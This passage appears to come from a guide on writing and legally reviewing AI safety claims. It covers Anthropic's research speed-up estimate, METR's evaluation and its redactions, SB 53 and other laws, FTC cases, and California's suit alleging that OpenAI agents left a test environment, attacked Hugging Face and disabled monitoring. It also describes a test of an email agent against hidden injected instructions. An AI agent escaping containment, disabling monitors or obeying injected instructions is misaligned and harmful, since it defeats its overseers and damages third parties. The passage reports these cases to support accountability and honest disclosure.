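Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which summarised the public version, reported that AI was making the research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

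*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public wording as "but not yet by a factor of 2" and compares it with the private version that METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, using figures from the private report. It thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

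Brinsa's essay is a secondary source for this wording and for the 1.97, but METR's own published conclusion is consistent with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

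The public sentence is easy to defend if taken literally, because 1.97 is less than 2, the number came from only one indicator, and Anthropic suspected that its central estimate was too high. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is also true of a speed-up of 1.2. Research that once took a year would take ten months at 1.2 times the speed, about six months and three days at 1.97 times, and six months at twice the speed. Readers who saw only the public sentence could not tell that Anthropic's estimate was so close to 2.

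The sentence also hid the company's doubt about whether the true figure was above or below 2. Suppose "more likely too high than too low" meant a 60% chance that the estimate was too high. That leaves a 40% chance that the true figure was above the estimate, and since the estimate was just below 2, most of that 40% would be above 2. The sentence would then have perhaps a one-in-three chance of being wrong, so it should have included "probably".

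Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two, in its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Because expected progress counts, a company measuring 1.97 on a rising trend could meet the threshold before it measured 2. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted version. She concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

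Anthropic soon changed its own description. Cotra reports that in a securities filing, where a misleading statement can bring legal liability, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A claim registry would list the risk report and both filings under one entry, so anyone who changed one document would have to reconsider the others.

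A claim card would have exposed the problem in August. Its uncertainty field would have contained "central estimate just below 2, plausibly above 2", and anyone comparing that with the proposed sentence would have seen that "plausibly above 2" was missing. Applying the caveat rule would also have exposed the omission, because a reader who knew that the company might already have passed an important threshold could reasonably act differently.

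A wording rule for numbers near a threshold would also help. A writer could say that a figure is above or below the threshold only if all the plausible values are on that side. Otherwise the writer should give the estimate, or describe how close it is, and say that the answer is uncertain. Anthropic could have written, "We estimate that AI makes our research almost twice as fast, and the true figure may already be higher." This sentence reveals nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, so a competitor probably couldn't use it.

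People who check claims usually look for exaggeration, so they would have passed this sentence, which made the number sound smaller. In a risk report, a smaller number is more reassuring. A reviewer should first work out whether overstating or understating would suit the company in that document.

### What METR could publish in November

On the same day as its review, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it investigated the speed-up itself using Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but received free tokens (use of Anthropic's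 models), which it spent mostly on data analysis.

Anthropic showed METR internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa, this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Several other numbers appear in the assessment or the coverage of it, and a careless writer could easily swap one for another:

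| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 1.9 | Growth since October 2025 in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, compared with earlier growth |
| 1.4 | The same comparison, using models from all developers |
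| 12 | How many times faster Anthropic staff felt at their own work, from informal polls on the messaging service Slack |
| Just below 2 | Anthropic's August estimate of its research speed with AI, compared with no AI |

The 1.9 figure has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit about equally well. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

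Even if we accept the judgement of "about 2", the most a writer could defend is "Progress has roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI". It doesn't support the claim that AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, because METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate went from 1 to 2, 80% of the increase is 0.8, so by this simple division AI alone would have brought the rate to 1.8.

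Readers can't check how METR narrowed the range of 1.1 to 2.9 down to "about 2", because METR also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. For an evaluator working inside a company, almost everything worth reporting is non-public, so the right to redact is very broad, even if the company intends to use it sparingly.

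According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In posts that Brinsa cites, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a better argument for secrecy than most companies have, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, the public also benefits when a method for speeding it up stays private. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it would have made for safety alone.

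METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It noted that the redactions left readers relying on its own judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it. In March, by contrast, METR had considered all five redactions reasonable and found that they had little influence on its conclusions.

METR reduced the harm from the redactions by disclosing as much as it could about them. Its terms let it reveal whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it.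 Without that warning, readers might have assumed the hidden evidence was conclusive.

The coverage lost some of these distinctions. Bot Mutiny's headline left out "on well-specified tasks", so readers could think it covered every kind of ability. Brinsa's subtitle claimed that the public "got the verdict without the evidence", although METR had published its benchmark analysis and the staff polls. "Without most of the best evidence" would have been accurate and still a serious criticism.

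### Whether METR is independent enough

The more evidence a company redacts, the more readers have to trust the evaluator. Some critics don't think METR has earned that trust in Anthropic's case. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

As evidence that METR is close to AI companies, Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, because the profession would generally object to auditors who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

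The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. After Gyges wrote in September, Anthropic announced that it had given up its veto. This change protects what METR publishes, but doesn't give METR any power to stay.

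The November assessment took the equivalent of one person working for about 28 weeks. That was enough to analyse benchmark data and interview fifteen people, but it would not be enough to check every safety claim that Anthropic makes.

METR is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to its *Updates*, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. These rules cover money, but an evaluator can depend on a company in other ways. METR receives free tokens from the companies it evaluates, and without access to their models and data it would have much less to publish.

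METR's published reviews are the best evidence that it is willing to disagree. In May 2026 it wrote that if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. In November it thought that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold without acknowledging it. But in March, May and November METR still agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low or very low. If the risk really was low, a rigorous evaluator would have reached the same verdict as a friendly one, so we can't tell from the verdict alone which kind METR is.

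*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists should be able to form their own views from the evidence in an evaluator's published report, trusting only that the evaluator isn't lying about the facts. They could then recognise an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator by its reasoning. Cotra, who was not speaking for METR, accepts that trade secrets and lack of time make complete openness impossible. METR's report on its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, for instance, described the methods but did not include the prompts or code.

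Cotra also notes that AI companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. This complicates Anthropic's reason for the redactions, because a redaction that avoids speeding up competitors may also keep them from becoming safer. A contract could let the company redact how it trains more capable models, but allow it to redact how it tests or monitors them only if publication would help an attacker.

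Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch, according to EconoTimes, that the evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis if the company has redacted the data, but a second evaluator with the same access could. OpenAI already has four assessors. If two of them examined the same question separately and agreed, readers would have to rely less on either one's judgement.

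### Writing about an outside review

A company that has gone through outside review will want to mention it in public and will be tempted to use a stronger word than "reviewed". The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR now has much deeper access, but a company should still write "audited by METR" only if METR agrees to the word.

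Selective quotation is a greater danger, because the quoted words are genuine. After the November review, Anthropic could have written that "METR agrees that the risk was low". That would have been accurate, but it would have left out the half of METR's sentence about the early warning threshold. The forbidden-wording field on the claim card should rule out quoting half of a two-part conclusion.

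For any claim that relies on an outside review, the "who ran the test" field should name the evaluator and record what it received from the company, what it examined, and whether the company could block or redact the report. If the company made redactions, the evaluator should write the public statement about them, because the company has an interest in making them sound minor. The laboratory that tested Courier might write:

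> We examined how Courier 4.2 handles hidden instructions in email, but not how it handles attachments. The company did not pay us. It read this report before publication and could redact working attacks and personal data, but could not change our conclusions. It redacted the text of six emails. Readers cannot fully check our success rate because it depends on those emails.

The contract should let the laboratory keep the last sentence, even though the company would probably prefer to end after "six emails". Customers need that sentence to decide how much weight to give the laboratory's number.

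## What the law requires of a safety claim

The lawyer in Courier's approval queue can block a page only by naming the rule it breaks. In the United States, that rule will mainly come from state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), consumer protection law or securities law. A claim can comply with one of these and still break another. For example, a true statement can break federal advertising law if the company had no evidence for it on the day of publication.

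### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

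Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the main rule on public claims. It prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from making such a statement about whether it follows its own frontier AI framework, the document in which it must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

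The reviewer first has to decide whether a sentence is about catastrophic risk. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the statutory definition, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon. Fortune (2026) shortened the threshold to "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage", which leaves out serious injuries. A reviewer using that summary could wrongly pass a sentence about an accident that seriously injures 200 people.

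Courier losing a customer's contract falls far below this threshold, so SB 53 has little to do with most claims about prompt injection. It matters much more for a system card that discusses biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

The law does not define "materially". In other areas of law, courts usually ask whether the information would matter to a reasonable person making the relevant decision. A wrong build number might not matter, but it would if the tested build had a safeguard that the released one lacked. "Misleading" also covers some accurate statements. For example, a developer could accurately write that no outside evaluator found a dangerous ability, when the only outside evaluator had no access to the finished model.

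The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. An executive may sincerely believe that a model is harmless, but that belief is hard to call reasonable if the company's own test team has reported the opposite. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators added the exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final law allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The ban on statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers, but the penalty applies only to large ones, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

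A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows why statements about a framework need to be checked separately. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026).

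That reply is probably a regulated statement too, where it concerns compliance with the framework. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI's reading could be reasonable even if a court later preferred another. But a reading the company wrote down before the release would be much better evidence of good faith than one it produced after a complaint. A claim card that cites a framework should therefore record which version was in force and how the company understood any unclear clause.

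SB 53 also lets a developer redact the documents the section requires only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Embarrassment and general commercial sensitivity are not permitted grounds. METR found that one passage Anthropic had labelled intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. To redact such a passage under SB 53, a developer would have to show that it contained a trade secret or met another ground. These limits apply only to the developer's own required documents, so an outside evaluator's contract can still allow much broader cuts to the evaluator's report.

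### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents the law required. That ban would have been narrower than California's because the state would have had to prove knowledge and the rule was tied to particular documents, but it was more explicit about omissions.

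Hochul and the legislature agreed to bring the law closer to SB 53. They also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Many older summaries describe the June text, so a reviewer should check the amended text.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law. A developer that publishes one system card for the whole country must comply with all three states' laws. A lawyer should record the text and effective date of each law instead of assuming approval under SB 53 is enough.

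### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it.

The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists several assurances and the facts that the state believes contradict them. Both columns below are the state's account:

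| What OpenAI allegedly assured people | What the state alleges was true |
|---|---|
| It kept experimental test sessions under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it missed or ignored signs that agents had left the test environment, and it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face |
| It monitored its models robustly | Its monitoring had "alarming gaps" |
| It tested models in research environments secure enough to contain them | The environment was flawed, and OpenAI went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient |
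| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed some protections during training and experiments, and broke its own internal policies |

The introduction paraphrases these assurances, but their exact wording will matter. "We monitor experiments" could be true of a system that misses a lot, while "We constantly monitor every experiment" is false if even one experiment was unmonitored. The date also matters because an assurance may have been accurate when OpenAI published it and become misleading after the company changed its test environment. A claim about a safeguard should expire when the safeguard changes, just as Courier's claim expires with a new build.

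The state also disputes how much OpenAI disclosed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If both figures use the same definition, it had disclosed at most a third of them. Whether the figure of 27 was misleading depends on whether OpenAI presented it as a total, as "we have identified 27 incidents" would suggest, or only as the number of incidents it had finished investigating.

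The complaint's title page lists two legal theories. Public nuisance concerns the danger that OpenAI allegedly created. California's Unfair Competition Law, which matters more for public claims, prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove a practice "fraudulent" under this law, the state generally has to show that people were likely to be deceived, and doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or that anyone lost money.

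A safety blog post may count as a business practice even if it sells nothing directly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court considered Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. It held that factual statements aimed at customers about a company's own operations could be commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political debate. An AI company describing how securely it tests models is in a similar position, although OpenAI could argue that some of its posts contributed to a public debate about policy.

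The title page does not mention SB 53, but that law could still play a part because the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other laws. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the state has to connect the statement to catastrophic risk or the company's framework, and the company can rely on the good-faith exception. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception and covers ordinary security claims.

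Its penalties are up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 violations can add up to $1 million. Courts have some freedom in deciding what counts as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications. A misleading sentence repeated on thousands of leaflets can therefore cost far more than one maximum penalty under SB 53. California is also seeking restitution, an order to stop the alleged practices, and any profits OpenAI made from them.

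OpenAI disputes the state's account. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports that OpenAI pointed to its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising misaligned behaviour. The first argument may help OpenAI in public debate, but it doesn't answer the accusation of deception, because a promise of secure containment needs more caveats if every laboratory has trouble containing its agents.

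After the incident, OpenAI said it was creating "more isolated sandboxes", restricting internet access and spending much more on monitoring (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). A company under investigation is under pressure to promise improvements quickly, and each promise needs a claim card as much as the original assurance did.

The state says OpenAI also held back evidence. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a formal demand for information in September. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI sent mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

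By early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had tested these allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated the allegation that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety.

Other plaintiffs are using similar laws. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other advocacy organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The groups want a court order but not civil penalties, which only public officials can seek under that law. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, Florida alleges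 that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. The Florida Attorney General also accuses the company of disregarding repeated expert warnings. These are allegations too, but they show the legal risk of using "safe" without saying which danger is meant.

### Evidence before publication

Federal advertising law would apply to Courier as well as to the largest AI developers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

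Under the rule that the FTC set out in 1972, a company must have a reasonable basis for a claim when it publishes it. Courier's team ran its 300-email test on 12–16 October. If the company had published "none of 300 emails succeeded" on 5 October, expecting a good result, it would have broken the rule even though the test later produced that result.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on factors including the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. If an advertisement claims a particular level of proof, for example by saying "laboratory tests show", the company must have at least that level. A claim that a product protects confidential files needs stronger evidence than a claim that it sorts newsletters, because customers who believe the first claim may remove other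 protections.

The FTC then considers the overall impression, sometimes called the net impression, that the words, pictures and layout together give a customer. A footnote saying "tested with 40 messages" won't correct a large headline saying "Your files can't leave your mailbox" if most customers would never read the footnote or would still believe the headline. In the five-minute check, a colleague reads the finished page to find out what impression it gives.

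When a claim has more than one reasonable meaning, the company may need evidence for each. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, made this point about IntelliVision, which advertised its facial recognition software as having no racial or gender bias. "Bias" could mean unequal error rates or something else. In Ferguson's view, IntelliVision could have defined the term, but because it didn't, it had to support every reasonable interpretation.

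### Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado

Three FTC settlements show how the rules apply to security and AI products. They record what the FTC alleged and what each company agreed to, not findings after a trial.

| Company | Claim | Problem alleged by the FTC | What the order restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv (weapon scanners) | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed weapons in schools and flagged harmless items such as laptops | Misrepresenting detection, false alarms, speed, costs or test results | Settled in federal court in November 2024 |
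| IntelliVision (facial recognition) | "Zero" gender or racial bias, and among the most accurate on the market | It lacked evidence for either claim | Claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing | Final order, January 2025 |
| Workado (AI text detector) | 98% accurate | An independent test on general text found 53% | Claims about effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence at the time | Final order, August 2025 |

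In its case against Evolv, the FTC described an October 2022 incident in which a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to about 50%. A company could have advertised the detection rate from one setting and the false alarm rate from another, and both would have been accurate even though no single setting produced both. A claim card should require paired results like these to come from the same settings.

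The settlement also gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts. Evolv sold to institutions, not individual shoppers, so a company can't avoid the rules by selling only to organisations.

IntelliVision claimed it had trained its software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variations of those images. "Millions of images" might have been defensible, but "millions of faces" implied millions of different people. The same problem would arise if Courier's team sent 30 emails ten times each and advertised "300 different attacks".

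IntelliVision also advertised that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video, and the FTC said the company lacked adequate evidence for this. Such an absolute claim about a security product needs either a design that rules out the attack or much more careful wording.

The main problem with Workado's accuracy figure was its scope. Workado told customers it had developed its detector on a wide range of material, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to work well only on academic text. On a test with equal amounts of human and AI writing, 53% accuracy on general text would be barely useful, because guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the 98% figure came from a fair test on academic writing, Workado might have been able to lawfully claim "98% accurate on academic abstracts", but it was not lawful to claim "98% accurate" without that qualifier.

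Breaking a final FTC order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation, so a company that has already settled risks much more if it exaggerates again. The FTC can also set an order aside, as it did in December 2025 for Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that might burden AI innovation. The Rytr case was about what customers could do with the tool, including generating fake reviews, not about false claims for its accuracy. The same FTC leadership had finalised Workado's order four months earlier, which suggests that the agency still expects companies to support claims about how well their products work.

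### Safety claims and share offerings

When an AI developer sells shares, investors become another audience for its safety claims. They may buy because they believe the developer can control its models or avoid expensive regulation, and they can lose money if it can't.

Before a public offering in the United States, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep its statements from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show they read the misleading statement. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing they investigated carefully, but the company has no such defence.

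Suppose a company sells 10 million shares at $100, and the price falls to $80 when investors learn that a safety statement was false. The investors lose $200 million. The company can reduce the damages it owes by proving that other news caused part of the fall, but they could still be far more than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

Calling a statement an opinion doesn't necessarily protect the speaker from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can create liability if the speaker doesn't believe it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if omitting facts about its basis makes it misleading. "We believe our models pose a low risk" suggests that someone has seriously assessed the risk. If the company has never done so, or its own safety team strongly disagrees, an investor could reasonably feel misled.

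Anthropic's 2026 filings show the extra care this requires. In the "factor of 2" case, the company first wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, then amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold, based partly on what it expected from future models.

The change from "may" to "has" matters legally because federal appeals judges in California have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for warning that something might happen when, the investors alleged, it already had. The change doesn't show that Anthropic's earlier wording was wrong, because its expectations could have changed between the two filings. But a registry entry for any warning with "may" or "could" should be reopened as soon as the event occurs. The amended sentence is also more useful than a bare announcement, because investors can see that it depends on a forecast.

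Federal law protects many of a company's forecasts and other forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful, specific warnings. This protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

US securities law also restricts how a company may promote itself outside the S-1 around the time of an offering. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public. Google added the interview to its registration statement, which made the interview subject to the same liability as the rest of the filing. A chief executive who improvises about safety on a podcast during an offering could create a similar problem. Ordinary product announcements to customers may be permitted, but someone still needs to check them against the filing.

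Investors can also sue over misleading statements made elsewhere, including on a company's website, but then they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds after hackers used its product to reach its customers. In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the case but let it continue over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which allegedly misdescribed its access controls and password practices. The judge found the company's praise for its own security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts too general to support a claim. The Commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

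### Whether liability makes companies say less

The SolarWinds ruling is a problem for anyone who wants informative safety claims, because a specific statement about passwords created legal risk while general boasting did not. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a company should replace "none of 300 emails succeeded" with "we take security seriously", which is legally safer but uninformative.

SB 53 may have a similar effect, because a company that never mentions catastrophic risk in interviews or blog posts can't make a false statement about it there. Frank discussion may also provide evidence for a later lawsuit. In the case against OpenAI, the state cites the company's long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks as a sign that it knew the danger. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents had been able to disable monitoring. Other companies may decide not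 to publish such reports.

A company cannot lawfully stay silent on everything, because the law requires some disclosures. A large developer must publish its framework and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

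This reply works only where there is a duty to disclose. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about its model, such as supported languages and intended uses, but doesn't have to publish a risk assessment. Large developers need to publish only summaries, which can be very short. The duties don't cover ordinary security problems such as prompt injection. Securities law leaves a similar gap. In *Macquarie* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, although they can sue over half-truths.

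Empty caveats are easier to discourage, because courts and regulators give them little weight. "No system is perfectly secure" won't correct a headline that promises security, and in securities cases a general warning protects a company much less than a warning about the specific problem. There is some evidence that legal pressure can improve warnings. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied the risk warnings in companies' annual reports. When the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks, updated the wording more and used more readable language. When the warnings became compulsory, the other companies caught up.

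Those companies had an incentive that AI developers often lack, since good warnings could protect their forecasts from lawsuits. The good-faith exception in SB 53 offers similar protection, but only for statements that the law would otherwise prohibit. Legislators could strengthen the incentive by explicitly protecting a company that publishes a test result with its method, raw counts and known gaps, as long as it hasn't hidden a contrary result. Without that, a small company will probably find vague claims less risky than detailed ones. A large developer must cover the subject in its system cards anyway, so careful detail is usually the better choice.

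### What to keep on file

A lawsuit may begin years after a launch, when the people who wrote the claim have left. No single law prescribes a complete file, so this is a recommended design:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The full page as customers saw it, with the places and dates of publication | What was the overall impression? |
| The claim card and test results, with a reliable record of when each was finished | Did the company have the evidence before it made the claim? |
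| Contrary results, and the reason they didn't change the wording | Was the claim reasonable? |
| The review log, including objections and what each approver had read | Did the company act in good faith? |
| The version of any framework that the claim mentions, with the company's reading of unclear clauses | Was the statement about compliance accurate? |
| The unredacted text and the reason for each cut | Was the redaction necessary? |
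| Matching statements in securities filings and investor presentations | Did the company tell investors and customers different things? |
| The date on which staff learned of a problem, and the date of the correction | How long did the company leave a claim online after it had reason to doubt it? |

Companies will be most tempted to leave out the contrary results. If Courier's makers had kept only the 300-email test, their file would look perfect until someone found Postbox-500 on another server. A note explaining how the launch page dealt with both results would be much better evidence of good faith than a file missing one of them.

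SB 53's five-year retention requirement covers only the information that a developer redacts from its required documents. For simplicity, a company could keep the whole file for at least five years after the claim last appears in public. Counting from first publication would be a mistake, because a reseller may still be using the claim three years later.

A detailed review log can give the company's opponents useful evidence. A log showing that an executive overruled the test team would be very damaging if the claim turned out to be false. The company can reduce that risk by fixing the claim when the test team objects. Once a lawsuit is reasonably likely, or the company receives a subpoena, it must stop any routine deletion of relevant records, including drafts its reviewers rejected.
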